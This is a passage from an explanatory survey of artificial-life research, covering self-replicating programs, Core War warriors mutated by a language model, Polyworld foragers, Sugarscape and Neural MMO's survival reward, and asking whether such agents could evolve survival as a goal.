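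Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were seldom present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutation, and the researchers conclude that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. However, a new replicator was far from safe. When the researchers inserted a hand-written one into random code, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. Half the time, a lone replicator is second in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it.

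SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced no replicators in billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over once researchers inserted them. The shortest replicator they managed to write was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none. The researchers suspect that replicators of this length are too unlikely to arise by chance.

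Later takeovers were mostly by replicators that copied themselves better. In a version that imitated the Z80, a real processor, the first replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method and formed a population of several types. Replicators that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them.

Some replicators also showed signs of defence. In one experiment, programs shared a single long tape with no boundaries between them, and execution started at random points. Starting in the middle of a replicator usually caused an error. The replicators that evolved had a long idle stretch before a short working part, which was only seven instructions long in one example. The researchers thought the likely explanation was that the idle code makes a bad start less probable, although it also slows copying. They did not test this by removing the idle code.

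Attack is harder to distinguish from reproduction. When the number of programs is fixed, a program can copy itself only by overwriting other code, so every successful copy destroys code whether or not that code was a competitor.

### Core War, with a language model supplying the mutations

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write programs called warriors that try to destroy one another. The game loads them into a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each, and any of them can overwrite any cell. A warrior can place an instruction called DAT in an opponent's path, which terminates any process that executes it. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout the memory, some search for the enemy before striking, and others copy themselves to many places. Copying can help a warrior stay alive, whereas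 Tierran programs benefit from staying alive because it lets them make more copies.

Ray remarked in 1991 that Core War programs, called warriors, could replicate but, fortunately, not evolve. He estimated that the game's language had about 10¹¹ instructions when the numbers attached to each instruction were counted, compared with 32 in Tierra, so random changes had little chance of producing anything useful. Other researchers later evolved warriors with random mutations, though mostly in small memories. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model makes the changes instead. The model receives a short manual for the game, an existing warrior, and a request to modify the warrior in ways that might improve its performance.

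In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to defeat all the previous champions together, and the winner joins them. To keep the search varied, it sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they reach, and keeps the best of each kind.

Warriors predictably evolve attack and defence, because their score rewards them for outlasting their opponents in battle and the language model starts with a description of the game. How well the tactics generalise is more informative. Warriors that evolved against a single opponent could between them defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but each beat only about 28 per cent. As warriors evolved over successive rounds against a growing set of champions, they did better against human-written programs they had not met during evolution.

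Programs from independent runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals, and attribute it to pressure towards a single general-purpose strategy. Competition may not be the only cause, because repeated editing by a language model might also push programs towards a common style.

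## Neural foragers evolved in Polyworld and later simulated ecologies

Programs in Tierra and Core War have little to perceive except one another's code. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, wanted evolution to work on agents that see, move and eat, because he thought evolving nervous systems in an ecology might be the right way to approach machine intelligence. His *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes the result, a flat world where food grows at random places and agents find it by sight.

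### How a Polyworld agent works

At each time step, the simulator draws the world from the agent's position. It takes one row of pixels and feeds their red, green and blue values to the agent's neural network. The network also receives the agent's current energy and a random number. It has seven outputs, one for each behaviour: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, lighting up the front of the body, and focusing, which widens or narrows the field of view. Food is green. An agent's body becomes redder as its attack output rises and bluer as its mating output rises, so other agents can in principle see what it is about to do.

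The genome sets the number of groups of neurons in the network, the size of each group, how densely the groups connect and how fast the connections learn. About 2,100 genes can specify a network of up to 185 neurons, whereas an earlier version that listed every connection needed 40,000 genes for 200 neurons. Other genes set the agent's size, strength, top speed and lifespan, and the share of its energy it gives to each offspring.

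The connections start with random strengths and change throughout the agent's life. At each step, the simulator adds the following amount to the connection between neurons i and j:

change = η × (activity of i − 0.5) × (activity of j − 0.5)

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and η is the learning rate set by the genes. The value of a connection therefore rises when both neurons are active or both are quiet, and falls when they differ. This is a form of Hebbian learning. The rule has no term for food, injury or death. Unlike some agents in a later section, these agents also inherit no separate network that evaluates how well they are doing. If learning helps an agent survive, it does so because of the agent's inherited wiring.

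Every behaviour, including eating, uses energy, and so do the agent's neurons and connections. At each step, the simulator adds a fixed amount to this energy use and multiplies the total by the agent's strength. A stronger agent does more damage in a fight but uses more energy for everything it does. Each agent has two energy stores. An attack drains only the first, which Yaeger calls health energy, and the agent dies when this reaches zero. Its carcass then becomes food containing the energy left in the second store, so a predator that kills a well-fed victim gets a large meal.

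Two agents reproduce when they overlap and both signal mating. Their offspring inherits a mixture of their genes, with some mutations. If a population can't yet sustain itself this way, the simulator can breed new agents from those with the highest scores. The score rewards eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve, so at this stage survival is partly rewarded directly. Once a population can sustain itself, agents leave offspring only if they survive long enough to mate. Some populations never needed the simulator's support, and others never managed without it.

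### The behaviours Yaeger observed

Yaeger describes only populations that came to sustain themselves. In an early world whose edges wrapped around, agents ran straight ahead at full speed and constantly tried to eat and mate. Food and partners were common enough that they ran into both. Elsewhere, agents circled the edge of the world, where they met partners and the carcasses of earlier runners.

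Another world had edges that killed any agent that crossed them. The population that solved this problem was made up of "dervishes", which turned rapidly all the time. Turning kept them away from the edges but still let them cover enough ground to find food and mates. This behaviour was self-preserving and persisted for hundreds of generations, but it didn't require the agents to detect the edges. Yaeger remarks that it would have worked just as well if they had been blind.

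In some later populations, agents sped up when something came into view, ran away or fought back when attacked, and slowed down on patches of food. In the most recent simulation, some circled food as they ate it and some followed other agents. Yaeger identified these behaviours by watching the agents and had not yet analysed the networks that produced them. Describing agents as "running away" may therefore overstate what happened. An attack lowers the victim's health energy, which is one of its inputs, so a simple link from low health energy to faster movement could produce the same response.

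### Why cannibalism paid

Yaeger called one recurring type of agent the "indolent cannibals". These agents stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. They were most common under the original rule, which gave newborns energy without taking any from their parents. Yaeger later required parents to supply that energy.

Suppose each newborn started with 50 units of energy. A colony that produced a newborn and later ate it could gain up to 50 units that no plant had provided, minus the energy spent on mating and fighting, so it could in effect live on its offspring. Under the corrected rule, the 50 units came out of the parents' reserves, and eating the offspring could at best return them. The colony now lost energy on every round and had to find food elsewhere. Cannibalism declined to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world,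 where agents that steered badly tended to collect.

Cannibal colonies still emerged when Yaeger removed the food that dead agents normally left behind. He concluded that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates rather than food. The original rule would have added to this advantage, because it let a colony produce new mates without losing energy. Agents in these colonies risk being attacked, but finding mates immediately can make up for a shorter life.

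### Selection for complexity that is good enough

Natural selection could make these networks steadily more elaborate, but a population of very simple agents will probably become more complex even if selection has no effect, because random changes can hardly make the agents simpler. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, separated the effects of selection from those of random change with a control that would be impossible in biology.

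They first ran Polyworld normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then restarted it from the same initial conditions and forced a birth or death at each recorded time, but chose at random which agents reproduced or died, so an agent's behaviour had no influence on either. Both runs had the same population size at every moment and similar opportunities for mutation. The researchers call the normal runs "driven" and the controls "passive". They made ten pairs of runs, with each run lasting 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations.

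Their measure of complexity is high when the neurons in a network share information while still doing different things. They calculated it as

C = H(all neurons together) − sum of H(each neuron, given all the others)

where H is entropy, the amount of unpredictability in a neuron's activity. Three neurons that switch on and off at random illustrate how this works. If they are independent, together they have 3 bits of entropy, but none helps to predict another, so C = 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always do the same thing, C = 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third is on only when those two differ, any two of them determine the remaining one, and C = 2 − 0 = 2.

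For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew significantly faster in the driven runs. The initial agents could not sustain a population, so their descendants had to improve or die out. Growth then levelled off in the driven runs, and by step 7,000 the passive runs had overtaken them. Complexity settled at an average of about 0.275 in the driven runs and 0.33 in the passive ones, and the difference remained significant until the end.

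Yaeger and colleagues attribute the plateau to selection having found a good enough solution. Once most agents could feed and mate adequately, a change to their networks was more likely to do harm than good, so selection removed changes that random drift would have kept. Genomes stayed much more uniform in the driven runs, which supports this explanation. In three of the ten driven runs, however, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had appeared and spread.

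Complexity rose higher, to about 0.9, when the researchers used the complexity measure itself as the fitness score, but the agents merely spun around. Survival pressure in this world therefore favoured more complex networks only as far as they helped agents to live and breed. If simple responses are enough for that, a lineage is under no selection pressure to evolve anything as elaborate as a representation of its own survival.

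### Whether the agents spread out in proportion to their food

The ideal free distribution is a standard prediction in ecology. If animals can move freely between patches of food, each patch's share of the animals should equal its share of the food. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* tested this in Polyworld with two bands of food at opposite ends of the world. One band was denser than the other in some runs and larger in others. The table gives the percentage of agents in the richer band, excluding those in neither band.

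| Food assigned to the richer band | Agents there when it was denser | Agents there when it was larger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 100% | 99% | 100% |

The match is close, although no rule specified how the agents should distribute themselves. The match depended on the agents' ability to exhaust a patch. When many agents gathered in the richer band, its food ran low, their numbers there fell and the food recovered. The researchers then changed the simulator so that it always replaced food in the band where an agent had eaten it. Almost all the agents moved to the richer band, because food remained easier to find there however crowded it became.

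The evolved networks did not need to estimate how much food or how many competitors each band held. An agent that goes where food is easiest to find helps produce the ideal distribution, as long as eating makes food harder to find. The experiment is good evidence of competent foraging, but the agents and the food supply together produced the orderly pattern.

Selection in this experiment also depended partly on a score the designers had defined. When the population reached its limit of 300, each new birth displaced the agent with the lowest score. In the complexity experiment, the researchers dropped this rule and instead made every action use more energy as the population grew.

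### Foraging without resets or rewards

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed scores. Most methods for evolving neural networks restore the environment at the start of each generation, so agents never live with the damage their ancestors did to it. Hamon and colleagues instead ran a single world of 200 by 400 squares for a million steps without a reset, with a population that could grow to 1,000.

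An agent starts with 3 units of energy, which is also the maximum. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each piece of food. It reproduces after keeping its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, and dies after 200 steps without energy or when it passes age 650. An agent that never eats runs out of energy after 120 steps, too soon to reproduce, and dies at about step 320.

New food grows mainly beside existing food and only rarely on bare ground, so an agent that clears a patch destroys most of its future supply. This made the world so fragile that the researchers had to tune its settings, and the population still collapsed in three of five runs.

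In the most closely studied run, food was plentiful at first and the agents ate it faster than it grew back. The agent population and the food supply then rose and fell in linked cycles, like those of predators and prey. Two types of agent coexisted. One type travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what it came across, while the other stayed beside a patch of food and waited for it to spread. The second surviving run contained mostly travellers, probably because its agents had left no large patches to wait beside.

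Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the first run and tested each one alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. For each 20-step period in which an agent could see food, they recorded whether it ate. Nine of the 50 ate significantly less often when food was abundant. At their 5 per cent significance level, two or three agents might have shown a significant difference by chance, so the effect is probably real in several of the nine but limited to a minority of the population.

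Food did not regrow in the test worlds, so leaving it uneaten brought no benefit. The agents could not detect this and still left food uneaten, as their ancestors had in worlds where restraint was beneficial. The behaviour therefore carried over to a new environment, though a very similar one.

When the researchers let the test agents reproduce, average consumption rose after offspring appeared, then slowed again. They attribute the rise to competition, which they say made even the restrained agents greedier. But the average covers all 50 agents, so it does not show what the nine restrained ones did. It is also unclear who benefits from restraint. An uneaten patch can feed the agent later, but it can also feed its offspring, which are born on the same square. Hamon and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future work.

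### Populations of more than 60,000

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world of about a million squares that supported more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies, but receive no reward. The total amount of biomass never changes, and parents must give some of their own to their offspring, so agents cannot create new food by reproducing, as Polyworld's cannibals did.

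In one set of experiments, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents sometimes wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died of thirst, leaving their biomass on land. Over time, most of the biomass in the water moved ashore, and in one typical run the population died out after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass could do better, as some evolved to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water, which the researchers call mining.

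In worlds of 256 by 256 squares, all four populations with a compass evolved mining and survived, while all four without one died out. Populations with a compass did worse in worlds of 64 by 64, where only two of four evolved mining and three died out. To test whether a large world was equivalent to many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. Mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that more mutations arise in large populations, and that a successful type takes longer to spread across a large world and displace the others.

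Mining was risky for individuals, and some agents died before they got back to the water even in populations that had evolved it. An agent that never left the water would have avoided this danger, but it would have found less and less biomass to reproduce with as the supply moved ashore.

The researchers also let agents attack one another in an ocean world. In the largest version, sighted agents spent about 1.5 per cent of their actions on attacks and killed roughly three agents for every four attacks. Blind agents attacked four times as often and killed about one agent for every four attacks. The sighted agents' higher kill rate may reflect hunting skill, but it is an imperfect measure because one attack hits a block of nine squares, so blind agents crowded into a cluster can also kill efficiently. In the smaller worlds, blind agents sometimes had the higher kill rate.

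When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from each attack, so that one blow no longer killed, populations evolved to attack less and grew larger. They evolved separate populations at each level of damage, so the result shows what selection favours under each rule, but not whether agents that had already evolved to attack would stop if their attacks became weaker.

### Competent foraging and the goal of surviving

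Whether any of these agents could have survival as a goal depends partly on what their networks receive and retain.

| World | Largest population | Input about the agent's own reserves | What can change within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyworld (Yaeger) | Just over 300 | Health energy | Connection strengths |
| Hamon and colleagues | 1,000 | Only whether it has just eaten | A small memory |
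| Bejjani and colleagues | Over 60,000 | Age, health and resources carried | Nothing in the network |

Agents in two of the worlds had inputs that let them respond to their own needs, but evolution may not have made use of those inputs. Burtsev and colleagues tested for such use by comparing populations with and without a signal of need. None of the experiments described here includes an equivalent comparison. Bejjani and colleagues removed the compass and vision from some agents but left every agent its internal sensor. A researcher could adapt the control proposed earlier for agents that chase prey by holding the energy reading constant and checking whether a forager still ate, fled and rested at the same times.

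The stricter test proposed earlier requires an agent to learn what an unfamiliar threat does. The agents in the largest of these worlds can't do this, because they have no memory and their networks don't change during life. Polyworld's agents might be able to. Yaeger hoped that someone would move an evolved agent into a maze and try classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. An agent would need an ability like this to learn that a new signal meant its own death.

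## Sugarscape: fixed rules, finite food, combat and inequality

Polyworld's foragers inherited neural networks that evolution could reshape. Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, instead gave every agent the same rule for finding food and studied what happened when hundreds of agents followed it at once. They built their simulation, Sugarscape, to study societies, so its agents can also fight, marry, trade and leave wealth to their children. An agent that runs out of food dies, so selection works through survival, without a score.

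### One agent looking for sugar

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join. Each cell can hold a limited amount of sugar, and the cells with the highest limits form two peaks, in the northeast and the southwest. After an agent empties a cell, the sugar usually grows back by one unit per turn:

sugar(t+1) = min(sugar(t) + 1, the cell's limit)

Agents differ in their vision, the number of cells they can see to the north, south, east and west, and in their metabolism, the amount of sugar they use per turn. Each agent also starts with a store of sugar, its wealth, which can grow without limit. The movement rule, as Bochman (2024), in *Sugar Scapes*, transcribes it, has an agent find the free cell in sight with the most sugar, go there and collect all of it. If several cells tie, the agent goes to the nearest. Its wealth w then changes as follows:

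w(t+1) = w(t) + sugar collected − metabolism

This is the energy budget from the first section, except that moving uses no extra energy. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a vision of 3, a metabolism of 3 and a starting wealth of 5.

| Turn | Best free cell in sight | Collects | Uses | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 units, two cells north (a tie with one three cells east) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
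| 2 | 2 units, one cell west | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 units, three cells south | 4 | 3 | 5 |

An agent with a metabolism of 1 that made the same moves would finish with 11 units. With a vision of 2, the original agent would not have seen the cell it chose on the third turn. If the next best cell held 1 unit, the agent would have finished with 2.

### How many agents the sugar can support

If the world starts with more agents than it can feed, the population falls steeply and then levels off at what Epstein and Axtell call the carrying capacity. Kehoe (2017) rebuilt Sugarscape in *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies* and found the same pattern. With a vision of 1 and metabolisms from 1 to 3, the grid supported an average of 181 agents. As in the original, the number rose when agents could see further and fell when they used more sugar.

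Agents with poor vision and a high metabolism are the most likely to starve, so the survivors see further and use less sugar on average than the starting population. But if no agent reproduces, this change comes only from attrition, as in the Energy Society.

In the original program, agents moved one at a time, in a new random order each turn. Kehoe also tried other orders while keeping everything else the same. The average population was 190 when agents kept one random order throughout, 161 when the program worked through the grid line by line, and 137 when all agents chose their moves simultaneously. Simultaneous movement requires a rule for agents that choose the same cell. Kehoe suspected that this rule explained the lower population, but the result was practically the same whether the winner was the nearest agent or one picked at random.

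The order mattered most when food was scarce. In one test, no cell held more than 3 units of food and every agent used 3 per turn, so no agent could add to its reserves. Small differences in movement then had large effects on the population. When agents used only 1 or 2 units, the order made little difference.

### Wealth and the Gini coefficient

To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell replaced each agent that died with a new one that had random traits and a random position. Wealth was distributed fairly symmetrically at first, but after a while most agents had little and a few had a great deal. This happened under a wide range of settings. Agents with above-average wealth often had both good vision and a low metabolism, but to be among the very richest, an agent also had to start life near a peak and live long.

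The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality. If n agents have wealths w₁ to wₙ with an average of w̄, it is

G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n²w̄)

Four agents with 10 units each have a Gini coefficient (G) of 0. If they have 2, 4, 6 and 28 units instead, the differences between pairs of holdings add up to 80, or 160 with each pair counted in both orders, so G = 160/320 = 0.5. If one agent owns all 40 units, G is 0.75. The maximum for n agents is 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 in a large population.

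In *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015), replacement agents start with between 5 and 25 units. If every whole number in that range is equally likely, their holdings have a Gini coefficient of about 0.23 before any of them moves.

Inequality can grow from there even among equally able agents. Suppose ten agents, aged 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 turns, each started with 15 units of sugar and have saved 2 per turn. Their incomes are identical, but the youngest has 15 units and the oldest has 195, and the Gini coefficient across all ten is 0.31. This helps explain why Epstein and Axtell found income, the sugar collected minus metabolism, to be much less skewed than wealth. An agent's wealth is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it forages.

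### Who may attack whom

Agents in the combat experiments belong to two tribes, Red and Blue. Each agent has a string of tags that are either 0 or 1, and is Blue if it has more 0s and Red if it has more 1s. A new rule replaces the movement rule. An agent looks at the cells in sight and rules out any occupied by its own tribe or by a richer member of the other tribe. It values the rest by the formula

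reward = sugar in the cell + min(α, occupant's wealth)

where α is a limit on plunder set by the experimenter, and the second term is zero if the cell is empty. The agent then rules out cells where it would be open to retaliation, meaning those within reach of a member of the other tribe who is richer than it is. It moves to the most rewarding cell left, or the nearest if several tie, and collects the reward. If the cell was occupied, the occupant dies.

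Suppose a Red agent with 20 units can see three cells.

| Cell | Reward at α = 0 | At α = 2 | At α = 10 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with 4 units of sugar | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Blue agent with 12 units, on 1 unit of sugar | 1 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Blue agent with 25 units, on 1 unit of sugar | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The Red agent takes the free sugar when α is 0 or 2 and kills the poorer Blue agent when α is 10 or unlimited. However, if the richer Blue agent can reach the poorer one's cell, the Red agent takes the free sugar whatever α is.

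The limit on plunder therefore affects what agents fight over. An occupied cell usually holds little sugar, because its occupant collected everything on arrival. When α is small, attacking is worthwhile only if the free cells nearby are almost empty, so the tribes compete mainly for good positions. When α is large, a victim's savings can be worth many turns of foraging, so killing is worthwhile even where food is plentiful. A successful attack also makes further attacks easier. At α = 10, the Red agent would have 31 units after the attack, less its metabolism, and could then attack the second Blue agent. A wealthier agent is a more valuable target, but fewer agents are allowed to attack it.

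The rule's "fear" of retaliation is only a filter that rules out certain cells, but it can make groups safer. A rich member of a poor agent's tribe protects it when nearby, although no rule requires the poor agent to stay close. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) describes agents with similar tags staying together for safety or attacking isolated opponents in groups.

Kehoe points out that the book leaves the filter partly undefined. Two programmers could therefore follow the printed rule and produce agents that differ in how cautious they are. An attacker might check for danger from its current cell or from its destination, and might or might not count enemies it can't see. The rule also doesn't cover the case where every cell is dangerous. Kehoe had the agent stay put, but it could equally have moved to the least dangerous cell.

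Tribes can also disappear without anyone dying. Under the culture rule, an agent compares one random tag with each neighbour and changes the neighbour's tag to match if it differs. In Kehoe's runs with culture but no combat, everyone belonged to the same tribe after about 2,000 turns on average, compared with about 2,700 in the book's example. Once an agent has converted its neighbours, it can no longer attack them or be attacked by them.

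A population can die out even when its members compete well as individuals. Epstein and Axtell cite a 1992 model by Ackley and Littman in which very capable and fiercely competitive agents remained few and eventually died out. When Ackley and Littman put less capable agents in the same world, their population grew and persisted indefinitely.

### Reproduction and inherited wealth

Selection can act once agents reproduce. Two neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are fertile, each has at least as much sugar as it was born with, and one of them has an empty cell beside it. Each parent gives the child half of its own starting sugar, so reproduction does not create free food as it did for Polyworld's cannibals. The child inherits vision and metabolism, each from one parent or the other. Without mutation, no descendant can see further than the best-sighted founder.

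The founders had a vision of 1 to 6 and a metabolism of 1 to 4. In the book's simulation, vision rose until every agent's was 6, and almost all agents ended up with a metabolism of 1. Kehoe found the same trends when agents moved one at a time. When they moved simultaneously, metabolism still fell to 1 but vision hardly changed.

Kehoe attributes this to competition for good cells. An agent that moves alone always gets the best cell it can see, so seeing further helps. When all agents choose at once, long-sighted agents tend to choose the same rich cells, and the losers take what is left. If the nearest agent wins every such contest, long vision is even less useful. In that case, average vision fell while the population grew and began to improve only when the population shrank. Like the removal rules compared earlier, the order of moves can change which traits selection favours.

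The book's population stayed stable, varying by about 10 per cent, but Kehoe's died out within 2,500 turns whatever order the agents moved in. Females are fertile for at most 35 turns and need just over two children each to sustain the population, and most agents never saved enough sugar for this. Kehoe did not know exactly how the original sugar was distributed, and small differences in the distribution might have decided the outcome.

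Kremer-Herman and Gupta had more success with a related experiment, in which they shortened the fertile period by ten turns. The population boomed, crashed and then settled, as in the book. They repeated the experiment with 20 other random starting conditions and found no large swings in four of them. They also complain that the book doesn't give the starting configuration for any of its results.

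Selection weakens when an agent's living children inherit equal shares of its sugar at its death. Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, reports that average vision declined under this rule, and quotes Epstein's explanation that inherited sugar "buffers you against natural selection".

Inherited sugar can also make up for a high metabolism. An agent born with 50 units that collects 2 per turn and uses 4 will have 30 units by age 10. Because it needs 50 to reproduce, it will die childless without an inheritance. If it inherits 100 units at age 10, it will still have 120 at age 15. It can then have three children, giving each 25 units, and they may inherit its poor metabolism. With inheritance, whether an agent leaves descendants depends partly on its parents' savings, which are not in its genome. Epstein and Axtell remark that some Social Darwinists oppose giving wealth to the poor because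 it interferes with selection, but overlook the same effect when the rich give wealth to their children.

### Trade for mutual benefit

In the trading experiments, agents need a second resource, spice, and die if they run out of either. Each agent values sugar at the amount of spice it would give for one more unit. If one agent values sugar at 4 units of spice and its neighbour values it at 1, the price is the geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2. The first agent gives 2 units of spice for 1 of sugar, provided the exchange leaves both better off. An agent with plenty of sugar but almost no spice can stay alive by trading with one in the opposite position, although neither has any concern for the other.

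Epstein and Axtell found that trade let the world support more agents but made wealth more unequal. Even agents with identical traits, starting supplies and preferences could end up unequally well off. Kremer-Herman and Gupta report that trade and lending raised the carrying capacity by 10 to 25 per cent in Epstein and Axtell's data, but they could not reproduce the effect in their own version from any of the random starting conditions they tried. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that trade helps more agents survive is less secure than the results for vision and metabolism.

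### Where the agents' self-interest comes from

Kremer-Herman and Gupta describe Sugarscape's agents as inherently greedy, with the sole aim of living as long as possible. The agents are greedy, but their movement rule does not represent survival as a goal. It makes them collect as much sugar as they can, which often keeps them alive, but it takes no account of how much they already have. An agent with 500 units of sugar and a metabolism of 1 has more than enough to last until the maximum age of 100, yet it chooses its next cell exactly as a starving agent would.

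Agents can also appear to have survival strategies that are not in the rule. In one experiment, half the world had a dry season while the other half had a wet one, and they regularly swapped. Some agents migrated to the wetter half, while others "hibernated" and waited for the sugar to return. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found both types in all 20 of their additional runs. All the agents followed the same rule, but migrators could see far enough to find sugar elsewhere, and hibernators had a metabolism low enough to survive on what was nearby.

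More importantly, the movement rule cannot mutate. Burtsev's agents also started with an instinct to find food, but evolution could have weakened it. In Sugarscape, selection can change vision and metabolism but not greed, because every agent is equally greedy. The simulation therefore shows what happens when self-interested foragers compete for limited food, but provides no evidence that self-interest would evolve. This limit is compatible with Epstein and Axtell's claim that simple local rules are sufficient to produce large-scale social patterns, because that claim doesn't require the rules to have evolved.

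Later work has replaced the greedy rule without letting it evolve. Digital Terraria Lab's *Simulations for Artificial Life and Machine Ethics* describes how the lab's researchers turn ethical theories into algorithms and test them in simulated societies. Two of their 2025 papers concern moral reasoning in conflict and agents whose greed can change. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, uses language models as the agents, an approach covered in a later section.

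To test whether greed would evolve, an experimenter could make it heritable. Epstein and Axtell suggest a suitable trait when they discuss pollution, which agents produce by harvesting and consuming sugar. If agents that collect more than they need took only half the surplus, pollution would fall, but each would collect less sugar. A gene could set the share of the surplus each agent takes, with random starting values. Selection could then favour either greed or restraint, depending partly on whether cleaner land mainly benefited the restrained agents' relatives or benefited everyone.

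## Neural MMO: learning to stay alive by reinforcement

Agents in Neural MMO begin with no useful movement rule and learn one by trial and error, unlike Sugarscape's agents, whose rule never changes. A learning algorithm rewards them for staying alive. Joseph Suarez, Yilun Du, Phillip Isola and Igor Mordatch released this game world in 2019 and named it after massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which large numbers of people play in one lasting world.

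### Food, water and combat

The map consists of square tiles. Agents cannot cross stone, and lava kills them on contact. An agent that enters a forest tile gains 5 units of food, and the tile turns into scrub. At each step, the scrub has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back into forest. An agent beside water gains 5 units of water, and the water never runs out.

Each agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 points of health. It uses one unit of each store per step. The agent loses one point of health per step when one store is empty, and two when both are. An agent that finds neither food nor water therefore dies after about 37 steps.

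Food limits how many agents the map can support. A forest tile takes 40 steps on average to grow back, so it can supply at most about one unit of food every eight steps. An agent needs roughly eight tiles to itself, so 128 agents need about a thousand.

At each step, an agent can move one tile and make one attack. A melee attack reaches one tile and does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent. A ranged attack reaches two tiles and does 2 points. A mage attack reaches three tiles and does 1 point, but it also freezes the target for two steps. For every point of damage, the attacker takes a unit of food and a unit of water from its victim, so a melee kill can bring in as much food as two forest tiles. New agents are immune for their first 15 steps.

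One agent enters at the edge of the map at each step until the world reaches its limit, and the researchers did not reset the world during training. Giving every agent its own neural network would have required too much training, so groups of up to 16, which the researchers sometimes call species, share one. Members of a group act separately, but the learning algorithm pools their experience to adjust their shared network.

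### The value of a survival reward

The reward in *Neural MMO* is r_t = 1 for each time step an agent is alive. Training adjusts the network to increase the sum

R = Σ γ^t r_t

which runs until the agent dies at time T. The discount factor, γ, is 0.99, so each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before it. For an agent with T steps left to live, the sum is

V = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

Multiplying V by γ moves every term along by one place. Subtracting γV from V therefore leaves only 1 − γ^T, which gives

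V = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

| Steps left to live, T | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 19.9 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 20.0 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 20.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps are worth 63.4 and the next 100 only 23.2, which favours caution. Suppose an agent can either live exactly 100 more steps or take a gamble with an even chance of dying at once or living 300 more. The gamble gives a longer life on average, 150 steps, but it is worth only 47.5, half the 95.1 value of 300 steps. The certain 100 steps are worth more, at 63.4. Without discounting, the gamble would be worth more. The researchers also got good performance without discounting, but training was less stable.

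The value depends only on the steps ahead, so it is the same for an old agent and a new one if both have 50 steps left. By contrast, survival late in life matters less under natural selection.

The next version, *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), changed the reward to 0 while an agent lived and −1 when it died. An agent with T steps left then expects −γ^T. Under the earlier reward it expected (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is the new value plus 1, divided by the constant 1 − γ, so the two rewards rank policies in the same order if γ is the same. But the researchers also lowered γ to 0.95, which shortened the agents' horizon. A death 100 steps away now had a weight of 0.006, compared with 0.37 at the old setting.

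During training, the 2019 system also learns a value function, which estimates V from what the agent can see. Because the reward is always 1, this is in effect a discounted estimate of the time until the agent's death. The researchers placed an imaginary second agent at each position around a first one and recorded how the estimate changed. After a few minutes of training, these changes formed a "bull's eye" pattern of avoidance around the first agent. In the later combat experiments, the estimates also reflected the ranges of the different attacks.

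So these networks learn to estimate something very close to their agents' survival prospects, which the foragers in Polyworld didn't have to do. The learning algorithm uses this estimate, but the network doesn't use it to choose actions. It computes the estimate alongside the agent's movements and attacks, from the same internal layer. An agent's network can therefore forecast its death accurately without using that forecast to plan.

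### How crowding affected foraging

A lone agent can survive easily in this world, because it has all the food to itself. The researchers wanted to know whether competition would produce more capable agents.

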